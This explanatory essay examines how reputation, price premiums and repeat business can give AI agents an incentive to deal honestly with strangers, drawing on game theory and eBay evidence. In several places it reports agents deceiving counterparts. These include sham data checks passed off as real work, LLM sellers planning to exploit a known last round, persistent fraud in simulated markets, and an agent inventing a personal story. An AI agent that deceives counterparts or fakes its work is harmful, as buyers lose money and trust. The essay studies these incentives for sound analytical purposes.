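# Reputation and repeated dealings as rewards for trustworthy AI agents

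## Why agents that meet as strangers need a reason to be honest

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person or firm by taking actions, such as placing orders, booking travel and making payments, as well as by producing text. Agents now shop, sell and haggle, and may do so with strangers. One argument is that agents need no outside rule to treat strangers honestly, because others will prefer to deal with an agent that has a reputation for honesty and will pay it more, so the agent benefits from being honest. Economists originally developed this reasoning to explain why merchants, shops and online sellers keep promises that nobody forces them to keep.

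Four parties involved with an agent are easy to confuse. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for. The operator configures and runs the agent, including writing its instructions and connecting it to accounts. A firm that sets up its own purchasing agent is both principal and operator, while a shopper who uses a technology company's agent is only the principal. The developer is the company that trained the model the agent runs on. The counterpart is the other party to a dealing, human or AI, whom the agent has no duty to serve. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, stresses that the legal principal remains a human or an institution even when software finds the seller, agrees the terms and pays. Some AI companies use "principal" more broadly. Anthropic, for example, counts itself, operators and end users as principals of the Claude models it develops.

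One consumer example is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. Within about six weeks, more than 10 million people had set one up. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, as Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). Here the shopper is the principal, Meta is the operator and the shop is the counterpart. Meta expects shops to use agents too, and is developing a standard with partners including Shopify and Walmart that would let people's agents deal directly with the agents of businesses.

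Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. No human approved any offer, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The principals were colleagues who met in person to hand over the goods, so anyone whose agent had misdescribed a snowboard would have had to face the buyer at work. The experiment shows that agents can find partners and agree on prices, but it gives little evidence about how they would treat someone their principal will never meet.

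Cheating here means gaining by deceiving the counterpart or giving it less than was promised. This excludes hard bargaining. In parallel runs of Project Deal, a stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The stronger model got a better deal for the seller, and deceit isn't needed to explain the difference. The definition also excludes falsehoods that bring no gain. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent chatted about moving into a new home, which it had made up.

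### A single sale between strangers

Suppose an agent sells data checking. A buyer pays it 10 in advance to search a file of records for errors. Honest work costs the seller 6, mostly in computing. Sham work, in which the agent changes a few entries and returns the file with a reassuring note, costs 1. The buyer values an honest check at 12 and a sham one at 0. The two will never deal again, and nobody else will hear how this sale went.

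| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer pays, honest work | 10 − 6 = 4 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 6 |
| Buyer pays, sham work | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −1 |

Once the buyer has paid, the seller gains 9 by cheating and 4 by being honest. A buyer who foresees this won't buy, so neither gains anything, although in an honest sale the seller would have gained 4 and the buyer 2.

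Raising the price or delaying payment doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. At a price of 11, the seller would earn 10 by doing sham work and 5 by doing honest work. The gain from cheating would still be 5, because that is the cost that sham work saves. If the buyer pays only after delivery, the buyer has the incentive to cheat instead, since a buyer who already holds the checked file keeps 12 by refusing to pay and 2 by paying.

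Game theorists study this situation with two standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the trust game, the first player has a sum of money and may send any part of it to the second. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much, if anything, to send back.

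The data-checking job is closer to the trust game than to the prisoner's dilemma, because the buyer pays first and then has to rely on the seller to do the work. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma are tempted to cheat, but a buyer who has paid in advance no longer can. Since the buyer would gladly pay a seller it could count on, a remedy needs to change only the seller's incentives.

This reasoning goes back at least to David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes his example of two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart and who each need the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help tomorrow, because by then the neighbour will have nothing more to gain. So the farmer stays at home today, and both lose their harvest. The method is to work out what the last mover will do and then reason backward to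 the first. The buyer of data checking decides to keep the 10 in the same way.

People do not always behave this way. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) ran the trust game between anonymous people, ruling out repeat play, contracts and threats of punishment. Backward reasoning predicts that nobody will send anything, but 30 of the 32 people who could send money did, and they sent an average of $5.16 out of $10, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour. However, an AI agent's conduct comes from its training and instructions, so how people behaved in this experiment is weak evidence of how an agent will behave.

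What the experiment does suggest is that a buyer need not assume the worst. Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, builds this into a similar example by supposing that a seller is honest with probability *p* and otherwise cheats whenever cheating pays. In the data-checking sale the buyer gains 2 from an honest seller and loses 10 to a cheat, so paying makes sense only if

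2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, that is, *p* ≥ 5/6.

A buyer of data checking must be at least 83 percent sure the seller is honest. In Tadelis's own example, where a good worth $25 to the buyer sells for $15, 60 percent is enough. The threshold is higher for data checking because the buyer can gain much less relative to what it could lose.

A less confident buyer could offer a lower price, but that can drive out honest sellers. Suppose that 40 percent of data-checking agents are honest. A job from an unknown agent is then worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.80 to the buyer on average, and nobody will offer more. Honest sellers, with costs of 6, would lose money at that price, so they withdraw. Sham sellers, with costs of 1, would stay, but once buyers work out that only sham sellers are left, they offer nothing. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in a 1970 article on the market for "lemons",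 or bad used cars.

Akerlof's sellers know something about their goods that buyers do not. Buyers face the same problem when a seller could do good work but skimps on it. An agent can fail a buyer in either way, because its model is too weak to find the errors or because its operator told it to save on computing.

### Law, values and reputation

Cheating has three usual remedies: the law can punish it, the seller may be honest by conviction, or a bad reputation can lose the seller future business.

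Law works best when the sum is large and the culprit is easy to find. A buyer who loses 10 on a sham check will not hire a lawyer. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist. Someone can still be held responsible for such deals. Birch (2026) observes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that agents have no money, rights or liabilities of their own, so a legal entity stands behind each one and pays from its account. But that entity can be hard to find. Anyone can create an address on an open blockchain without proving who they are, and Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) warn in *Tempting the Agent* that whoever controls a cheating agent there may abandon it and start another with few consequences.

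A developer can try to train honesty into an AI model, which human traders cannot do to one another. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks for helpfulness without unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. A model that had fully absorbed this would do the honest check even in a one-off sale, at a cost of 5 to its principal. But a buyer decides whether to pay based on what it believes about the seller, and a stranger usually cannot see which model an agent runs on or what instructions it has received. A sham seller can also claim the same values at no cost. Good values therefore protect a buyer who happens to deal with an agent that has them, but they do much less to persuade a wary buyer to pay in the first place.

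Reputation requires less goodwill. A seller that cheats today gains an extra 5. If later buyers learn of it and go elsewhere, the seller loses the 4 it would have earned on each future job. If enough jobs lie ahead and the price leaves a profit worth keeping, even a seller with no scruples earns more by being honest. Buyers don't need a court or a concern for justice, because each avoids the cheat to protect itself. The same buyer doesn't have to return either. Tadelis explains that it is enough for future buyers to see what the seller does now. Gatta and colleagues treat a good name as a form of capital that brings in orders and that its owner destroys by cheating.

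Online marketplaces brought together millions of strangers who had little reason to trust one another, and many observers credit eBay's success to its feedback system. That success does not show how well reputation works on its own, because centralised platforms have other ways to deter cheating. Gatta and colleagues note that they can also suspend or exclude sellers, keep transaction histories, and demand verified payment details or business credentials. In an open market of agents, a poor rating may be the only penalty for cheating.

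### What has to hold for reputation to work

Between an act of cheating and its punishment by lost business lie five conditions. For the data-checking agent they are as follows.

1. Buyers can recognise the agent. The name they see tomorrow must belong to the same seller that did today's job. Birch tells merchants that they will need to know which agent is placing an order, for whom, and whether that party authorised it. Buyers have similar questions about an agent that sells, and registries of agents are one attempt to answer them.
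2. Someone notices the cheating and attributes it to the agent. A buyer who never discovers the remaining errors has no complaint to make, and one who does discover them must be able to rule out other causes.
3. Word reaches later counterparts. The cheated buyer has already lost the 10 and gains nothing directly from warning others.
4. Those counterparts act on what they hear, by going elsewhere or by offering less. A buyer that looks only at the lowest price leaves the cheat as well off as before.
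5. The loss falls on someone who can change the agent's conduct.

Each condition depends on the ones before it, and a failure at any point lets the cheat keep the gain. Moderate weaknesses also add up. If each condition held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, only about 59 percent of cheating would lead to a penalty for the right party. The lost business would then have to be worth about 8.5 to the seller, rather than 5, to outweigh the gain.

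A shopkeeper easily meets the last condition, because the person who cheats also loses the customers and can decide to stop. With an agent, these roles can fall to different parties. Suppose that a small firm sells data checking under its own name through an agent that another company operates, and that the operator has set the agent to skip most of the work to save on computing. Customers blame the firm and leave. The firm may be unable to see the settings or tell what went wrong, while the operator goes on collecting fees from its other clients. The penalty reaches the operator only if the firm traces the fault and takes its business away. Gong describes how these chains can grow longer, with one agent relying on a model, a data supplier, a payment service and further agents, each under someone else's control. The agent itself has no money to lose, so lost sales can improve its conduct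 only through a person or company that bears the loss and can retrain it, give it new instructions or switch it off.

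## How repeat business pays for honesty

The data-checking agent saves 5 each time it does sham work. Lost business outweighs that saving only if the seller expects enough future jobs and earns enough on each. Let *p* be the price, *H* the cost of honest work and *L* the cost of sham work. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the seller gives to the next job relative to the present one, and it includes the chance that there is a next job. The detection probability *q* is the chance that buyers notice an act of cheating and trace it to the agent. Suppose that nobody hires the agent again after buyers trace cheating to it.

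An honest seller earns *p* − *H* on every job. The next job counts at weight *d*, the one after it at *d*², and so on, so all future jobs together are worth *d*(*p* − *H*)/(1 − *d*) today. Cheating gains *H* − *L* now and destroys that future income with probability *q*. Honesty therefore pays when

*q* × *d*(*p* − *H*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *H* − *L*,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *H* + (1 − *d*)(*H* − *L*)/(*dq*).

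The term added to *H* is the smallest price premium that keeps the seller honest. The same condition applies to a seller that plans to cheat on every job until buyers find out.

At the original price of 10, with certain detection, honesty needs a *d* of at least 5/9. If *d* reflects only the chance of another job, the seller needs to expect just 2.25 jobs on average, including the present one. A *d* of 0.9 corresponds to ten jobs on average, and the lowest honest price then depends heavily on detection:

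| Detection probability | Lowest honest price at *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.56 |
| 0.1 | 11.56 |
| 0.05 | 17.11 |

The buyer values an honest check at only 12, so honest sales are impossible when buyers detect 5 percent of shams. They would have to detect at least 9 percent for any price to suit both sides.

### Why an honest price stays above cost

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out this reasoning for ordinary firms. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that buyers instantly share news of any cheating. Even with well-informed buyers, a firm whose price only covers its costs will cheat, because it has no future profit to lose. Klein and Leffler compare the premium over cost to "protection money" that consumers pay to get what the firm promised.

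New sellers would normally eliminate this kind of profit by undercutting the old ones. Klein and Leffler argue that buyers prevent this by refusing offers that are too cheap. Suppose that *d* is 0.9, detection is certain, and an agent offers to check data for 6.30 a job from now on. It would gain 5 by cheating and lose future profits worth only 2.70. A buyer who knows these costs will expect a sham and turn the offer down, so the minimum price is 6.56.

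That explains why newcomers can't undercut, but they might still enter at 6.56. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats the premium as repayment for the cost of building a reputation. In the working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), newcomers must first sell at the price of the lowest-quality product, because if buyers paid them more, anyone could enter, cheat once and leave with a profit. So a new data-checking agent would do its first honest job for 1 and lose 5. At *d* = 0.9, the premium of 0.56 on each later job is worth 5 at the outset, so the owner of a reputable agent earns back only the initial loss.

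Shapiro's formula for the premium, put in the terms used here, matches the honesty condition. It also implies that ruling out the worst shams is a remedy, besides better detection. Suppose a quick test lets buyers catch the crudest fakes, so that the cheapest sham that passes costs 4 instead of 1. If *q* is 0.1 for shams that pass, the lowest honest price falls from 11.56 to 8.22, because cheating now saves only 2.

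Buyers rarely know a seller's costs, so a price of 8 might include a large premium or might reflect wasteful production. Klein and Leffler suggest that sellers can reassure buyers by spending money they cannot recover, for example on a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. Such spending makes sense only for a firm that expects to earn it back from future profits. On this account, a celebrity endorsement can be informative even if the celebrity never uses the product, because it shows buyers that the firm has a lot to lose.

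Rasmusen and Perri (2001) showed in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* that conspicuous spending works as a signal only when some sellers can do good work at lower cost than others and buyers can't tell which. If all sellers have the same costs and buyers know them, the spending attracts nobody, and the firms already in the market keep their profits. To work, the spending must at least equal what a sham seller could make before leaving. A single sham check sold at 6.56 nets 5.56, so a seller that has visibly spent 5.56 on its name gains nothing by cheating once and disappearing. An honest seller recovers the same sum through the premium.

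Rasmusen and Perri also describe a market in which buyers expect every newcomer to cheat. Because no one will buy, no firm enters, and nothing happens to change buyers' minds. A high enough premium makes honesty worthwhile only if buyers are willing to try the seller.

### Two ways in which software raises the premium

Equipment can deter cheating too. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm with machinery it cannot resell at full value loses money when its customers leave, whereas a firm that rents by the month can close without that loss. An owner whose agent runs on rented computing power has little to lose in this way, so deterring cheating depends more on the price premium or on deliberate spending on the agent's name.

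Software also weakens an assumption that Klein and Leffler considered safe, that a cheat cannot expand its output enormously. They calculated that at an interest rate of 5 percent, a high enough price still deters cheating unless the cheat can increase its output more than 20-fold. Most factories would run into rising costs long before that, but an operator may be able to start many more copies of an agent within minutes, and sham work uses little computing.

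Suppose *d* is 0.9 and a data-checking seller that cheats can sell five times as many jobs before buyers find out. The lowest honest price then rises from 6.56 to 11. With six times as many jobs it is 13.50, which is more than the check is worth to the buyer. With ten times as many, no price is high enough, because each increase in price adds as much to the proceeds of cheating as to the value of staying honest. The cheat would need to find that many buyers at once, which a well-known agent could do more easily than a new one. Klein and Leffler give money as an example of a product for which this mechanism fails, since an issuer can print more at almost no cost.

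A good reputation has a similar drawback for agents that handle clients' funds. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that earns a fee on the business entrusted to it but could instead steal part of that business. A better reputation brings in more business, which raises both future fees and the amount the agent could steal. In a simplified version with steady business, where the agent could steal everything but would then never work again, honesty is at least as profitable as theft only if the fee is at least 10 percent of the funds handled at *d* = 0.9, or 1 percent at *d* = 0.99.

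### When sellers compete on price

Klein and Leffler's minimum price depends on buyers distrusting any cheaper offer. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argued that this distrust is not always rational. Sham work saves the seller 5 at any price, and the profit expected on later jobs keeps the seller honest. A seller that cuts its price for one round and expects to charge 6.56 again afterwards therefore still has good reason to do honest work.

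Suppose two agents each serve ten customers a round at a price of 6.56. One of them charges 6.20 for a single round and permanently wins four of its rival's customers. Its profit that round falls from 5.56 to 2.80, but the four extra customers add 2.22 to its profit in every later round, and those additions are together worth 20 today. The price cut is clearly profitable, and buyers are right to trust it.

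The rival can do the same. If both keep cutting, prices fall towards 6 and sellers lose the premium that gave them a reason to be honest. Kranton proved that where a price cut wins enough lasting customers, there is no equilibrium in which sellers always provide high quality, unless they also punish one another for cutting prices. Competition alone may therefore not make agents honest, because buyers can push prices down to the cost of honest work.

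If a price cut attracts customers for only one round, the seller has little to gain by treating them well, so they should stay away. When the number of customers varies, sellers are most tempted to cheat in busy rounds. Kranton's formula implies that if the busiest round brings three times the usual number of customers, the lowest price that keeps sellers honest rises from 6.56 to 7.67.

Kranton suggests that medieval guilds protected quality partly by limiting competition. German butchers' guilds forbade members to mix worm-eaten meat into sausages or add flour to lard. Guilds also banned work after nightfall and restricted the number of apprentices in a shop, which held down output and kept prices up. Guild members benefited from high prices whatever the effect on quality, so this history doesn't show that the limits were needed to protect quality. Kranton also reviews modern evidence,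 which is suggestive but sparse. Advertising lowered the price and quality of optometrists' services in the United States, and more profitable American airlines had better safety records.

Laboratory experiments with people provide more direct evidence. Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, compared markets with fixed prices to markets where sellers set their own. Price competition made the markets less efficient because buyers focused too little on sellers' reputations for quality. Fixing prices too low also led buyers to focus less on quality and sellers to provide less of it. Buyers still did better with several sellers than with a monopolist, so limiting the number of sellers to protect the premium can hurt buyers.

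AI agents could increase price competition, since a buyer's agent can easily compare many offers. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets for expert services in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* and found that language-model sellers quickly learned to lower their prices. Language-model buyers chose mostly by price, and fraud remained widespread over repeated rounds.

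In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market run by GPT-4o agents in which some sellers could put down a deposit that they would forfeit if a buyer proved their claims false. Under two kinds of financial pressure, deposits reduced deceptive sales to an average of one or none per run. When sellers received messages about a price war, deceptive sales averaged 8.0 per run with deposits and 9.8 without. Each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between them. The platform fixed all prices, so the sellers were reacting to talk of a price war, not to thinner margins.

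There are alternatives to higher prices. In *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, MacLeod (2006) compared the repeat-purchase mechanism with other arrangements and concluded that it is generally not the most efficient. In many situations, paying for performance or improving the legal system would produce more. For data checking, the buyer could pay a bonus for each error found, although the buyer would then have to be trusted to pay it.

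### The last job

Even a generous premium won't keep an agent honest if both sides know which job will be the last. Suppose an agent will do exactly ten jobs for a buyer. On the tenth it has no future business to lose, so it gains 5 by cheating, and a buyer who foresees this won't order that job. The ninth job then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it. Repeating this reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, leads the buyer to refuse even the first job.

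The result changes if the seller doesn't know which job will be the last. If there is always a 90 percent chance of another job, the seller faces the same choice every time, and a price of 6.56 is enough when detection is certain. Klein and Leffler note that the unraveling requires buyers to know a date beyond which the firm will not produce.

If only the seller knows when the dealings will end, buyers keep paying and the seller cheats the last of them. Something like this seems to happen on eBay. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44 percent before they left the site. In the GPT-4o market, every seller said when asked that it planned to exploit the end of the game, but the number of low-quality goods was highest in the first round, at about 48, and stayed between 10 and 13 afterwards.

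Other language models differ greatly in how they treat a known last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play ten-round cooperation games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and told them the number of rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round.

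A counterpart that had watched Gemini 3 Pro for nine rounds would have had little warning of what it did in the tenth. Claude's behaviour suggests that training can sustain some cooperation when the prospect of future business no longer does, though Affonso notes that the model may not have applied backward induction. The leading models played only one game in each condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

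In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without being told when it would end. They saw only the current round number, and average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through the final round. This fits the theory, but the two studies differed in other ways, so the hidden end may not explain the whole difference between their results.

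Models can also misjudge how long a relationship will last. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a Gemini model's reasoning in a game where each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last. The model argued for cooperating at first because it expected four rounds, but the correct average is 1.33. With that game's payoffs, even the threat of permanent retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, and here it was 25 percent. The model's argument for cooperation depended on an arithmetic mistake that a more capable model might not make.

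### What shortens or lengthens an agent's horizon

Retiring an AI model can create a known last round, but only if the agent's name disappears with it. An operator that moves the agent to a newer model under the same name keeps its customers and still has a reason to treat them well. Those customers must then judge whether the agent's old record applies to the new model. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent with GPT-5 Mini.

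Some operators start an agent for one task and then shut it down, so the agent may have no future dealings of its own to consider. In *SCARCE* (2026), teams of coding agents appealed to reputation six times when their memory lasted for the whole task and never when it did not. The numbers are small, but they fit the paper's conclusion that agents need memory to behave as though relationships matter. An operator that expects to return to the same market could pass a record of past dealings from one short-lived agent to the next and tell each one to protect the operator's reputation.

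An agent also has less future business to lose by cheating when buyers search the whole market afresh for each job and don't share information. Suppose a buyer picks at random among ten equally good data-checking agents for every job and tells nobody about cheating. An agent that cheats this buyer loses only a tenth of the buyer's future jobs. At *d* = 0.9, the lowest honest price is 11.56 even if the buyer always detects cheating. This is the same price as for a buyer who detects only one sham in ten but otherwise always returns to the same agent. With twenty agents, the price is 17.11. If buyers can see how an agent treated others, they can still punish it for cheating, however often they switch.

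The reward for honesty depends on how soon buyers learn of cheating, even when an agent's next job is only minutes away. If word takes a day to spread, an agent that does a hundred jobs a day can fake a hundred of them before buyers find out. Shapiro's treatment of delays can be used to calculate the effect. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that the agent's business will end for unrelated reasons. The lowest price that keeps the agent honest when checking data is then 6.05 if word of cheating spreads after one day, 7.76 if it takes 30 days, and 13.35 if it takes 90 days, which is too much for the buyer. The number of jobs per day doesn't change these prices, because faster trade increases the gain from cheating and the later loss in the same proportion.

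A long-lived owner can give a short-lived agent a longer time horizon. Klein and Leffler argue that a chain or a firm with many products needs a smaller premium, because customers buy from it more often and a disappointed customer may abandon everything it sells. An operator with fifty agents under one name could benefit in the same way. In Rasmusen's (2012) formal version of their model, however, a firm can use its reputation in one market to support honesty in another only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. A firm that charges the lowest price that supports honesty on every product has no spare profit to lose, and it can cheat in all its markets at once.

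## How a track record changes what buyers believe and pay

In Klein and Leffler's model, every firm cheats whenever cheating is profitable, so a clean record shows only that cheating has not yet been profitable. AI agents, however, differ in ways that buyers cannot see. One may run on a model trained to be honest, while another may have instructions to cut corners. Game theorists call such a hidden trait a player's type, and a track record helps buyers guess it. In *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) distinguish learning a seller's type from predicting what it will choose to do. They argue that reputation combines the two in most real markets.

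### Learning from honest deals

Suppose that 20 percent of data-checking agents are committed to honesty and always do the work. The rest do honest work half the time, at random, and buyers can see the true result of every past job. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause in light of the evidence, the chance that an agent with *n* honest jobs and no shams is a committed one is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ).

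| Honest jobs so far | Chance that the agent is committed | Chance that the next job is honest | Most that a buyer will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 7.20 |
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 8.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 9.00 |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 10.00 |
| 5 | 89% | 94% | 11.33 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 11.98 |

The last column is the value of an honest check, 12, multiplied by the chance of getting one. Buyers will pay the usual price of 10 only after three honest jobs. The first five jobs add about 4 to what a buyer will pay, and the next five add less than 1. After a single sham, the chance that the agent is committed is zero, and its next job is worth 6 to a buyer, the same as the cost of honest work.

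Real agents also make honest mistakes. If a committed agent disappoints one customer in twenty, a complaint after five good jobs cuts the chance that the agent is committed from 86 to 38 percent. After twenty good jobs, the same complaint leaves that chance above 99.9 percent.

Sales on eBay show a similar pattern. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports figures from one day in 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those with no earlier complaint received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71 percent of their sales, compared with 2.50 percent for those with exactly one complaint. Sellers with at least 500 positive ratings received no neutral or negative ratings in 658 sales, whether or not they had one earlier complaint.

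### How a few honest agents discipline the rest

The dishonest agents in this example act at random, but a calculating seller would copy the ones committed to honesty for as long as that was profitable. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that such imitation can sustain cooperation even when both sides know which round will be the last.

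In Kreps and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets *b*, which is less than 0. They supposed that one player believes there is a small probability *q* that the other can only play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.

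If the other player is an ordinary, calculating one, it reveals this as soon as it makes a move that a tit-for-tat player would not make. Backward induction then applies, and both players earn 0 from the next round on. The ordinary player therefore earns at most a single payoff of *a* by revealing itself.

The doubtful player can cooperate until the other player defects. With *n* rounds left, this earns at least *qn* + *b* on average, because a tit-for-tat partner would cooperate to the end and an ordinary one can exploit the doubtful player only once. By playing tit for tat, the ordinary player ends up with nearly as much as its opponent, so its future is also worth more when more rounds remain, while the gain from defecting does not grow. Kreps and colleagues proved that the ordinary player sticks to tit for tat while more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q* rounds remain.

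The number of rounds in which either player defects therefore has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and *q* = 0.1, and excluding equilibria that forgo gains available to both players, nobody defects until at most 73 rounds remain, whether the game has 100 rounds or 10,000. This bound is loose, and cooperation may last much longer.

The same reasoning applies to data checking at a price of 10. Suppose some agents are committed, all others are purely calculating, buyers see every result and everyone knows how many jobs there will be. A calculating agent cheats on the last job, so the last buyer pays only if the chance that the agent is committed is at least 5/6. The buyer before that needs a chance of only (5/6)², because a calculating agent that wants the last job has a reason to do some honest work now. With *k* jobs to go, a chance of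 (5/6)*ᵏ* is enough. A calculating agent with 100 jobs ahead of it does the first 91 honestly if 20 percent of agents are committed, and the first 74 if only 1 percent are.

A developer that trains its models to be honest can improve the conduct of agents that run on other models, as long as buyers cannot tell the agents apart. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation survives even when the buyer knows that the seller is calculating, provided the seller is not sure that the buyer knows. The seller keeps pretending to be honest, and the buyer goes along with it because both gain.

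The result depends on which types people consider possible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, points out that a small chance that a firm is the type that always gives in would not help it scare off competitors. Economists have also shown that almost any outcome better than mutual defection can be an equilibrium if the modeller picks a suitable type. Even so, the model appeared to predict people's behaviour well when Andreoni and Miller tested it in a laboratory for *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

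### What a patient seller can count on

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) found a result that depends much less on the choice of types. In their model, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. There is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. In every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player then earns almost as much as if it could bind itself to that action in advance.

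Wolitzky gives a short proof, applied here to data checking. Buyers will not pay 10 if they think the chance of honest work is below 5/6. Each time they hold this view and then see honest work, Bayes' rule multiplies the chance that the agent is committed by at least 6/5. Starting from 20 percent, this can happen at most eight times, because a ninth would take the chance above 100 percent. Starting from 1 percent, it can happen at most 25 times. An agent that is always honest therefore meets only a limited number of such buyers.

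Suppose all eight sceptics come first, and the agent has to win over each one by doing a free job that costs it 6. The agent's average profit per job, with later jobs discounted, is −1.70 at *d* = 0.9, 3.23 at *d* = 0.99 and 3.92 at *d* = 0.999. An agent that buyers trusted from the start would earn 4 per job.

The free jobs are essential because buyers learn nothing about an agent they refuse to hire. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs changing when players move in turn, since different strategies can then look the same. Buyers can't tell an honest agent from a dishonest one if nobody hires either, and this is how Rasmusen and Perri's market stays empty. Free trials and Shapiro's low introductory prices are two ways to get buyers to try an agent.

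The guarantee also assumes that each buyer cares only about the present job. Wolitzky explains why it can fail when the buyer is long-lived too, such as a purchasing agent that returns every day. Even if that buyer has seen only good conduct, it may fear that the seller will behave differently once it begins to trust the seller. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that reputation can be worthless even to a patient player whose every action is visible, if the players' actions affect the chance that dealings end for good.

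### Why reputations fade when buyers see only results

Buyers of data checking usually can't tell from the result whether an error came from a sham check or an honest mistake. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that, under these conditions, a strategic player cannot indefinitely keep a reputation for conduct that would not be in its interest in a single deal.

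One lapse exposes a seller if buyers can see everything it does. Cripps and colleagues argue that when buyers see only noisy results, a long good record leads them to put one bad result down to chance, as with the complaint after twenty good jobs. The seller can then cheat occasionally with almost no harm to its reputation. But the cheating makes its results slightly worse than a committed seller's, and over a very long run buyers eventually learn which type they are dealing with.

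This does not contradict the guarantee for patient sellers, which concerns average profit measured from the start. The reputation may not fade until much later, and the theorem does not establish when. Even after buyers learn that a seller is calculating, the price premium and the threat of taking their business elsewhere can still keep the seller honest, if buyers detect enough of the cheating.

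Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing buyers' doubt about the seller's type. Wolitzky describes later work in which even a small, constant chance that the type changes is enough to sustain a reputation. This condition may fit AI agents better than human sellers, since an operator can replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions at any time. That possibility gives buyers a reason to keep checking recent results.

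Reputation can also persist when buyers have short memories, but with worse effects. In a model that Wolitzky attributes to Liu and Skrzypacz, buyers see only a seller's recent conduct. A seller whose visible record is clean exploits its customers, gradually regains their trust, and then exploits them again. A marketplace that displays only an agent's latest ratings could lead to the same cycle.

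### What a good name was worth on eBay

Most of the evidence on what a track record earns comes from eBay, where buyers normally pay before the seller ships. Resnick and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies. Most found that buyers paid more to sellers with better ratings, but three found no benefit from positive ratings. The studies also shared a weakness, because sellers with good ratings may write clearer listings or answer questions faster, which could explain the higher prices.

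Resnick and colleagues ran a field experiment to separate the effect of a seller's rating from the effect of the seller. Their co-author John Swanson was an established dealer in vintage postcards, and his eBay name had a net score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. Swanson prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. The experiment randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established name and the other to one of seven new names he had created. The same person packed and shipped every lot, and the two lots in a pair went on sale in different weeks.

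Over twelve weeks and 198 usable pairs, the established name sold 63 percent of its lots and the new names sold 56 percent. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more to the established name, or about $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. With so few pairs the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 18 percent. Part of the premium may reflect buyers' own experience with the dealer, since people who had rated the dealer before the experiment accounted for 24 percent of the bidding on the established name's lots and 11 percent on the others.

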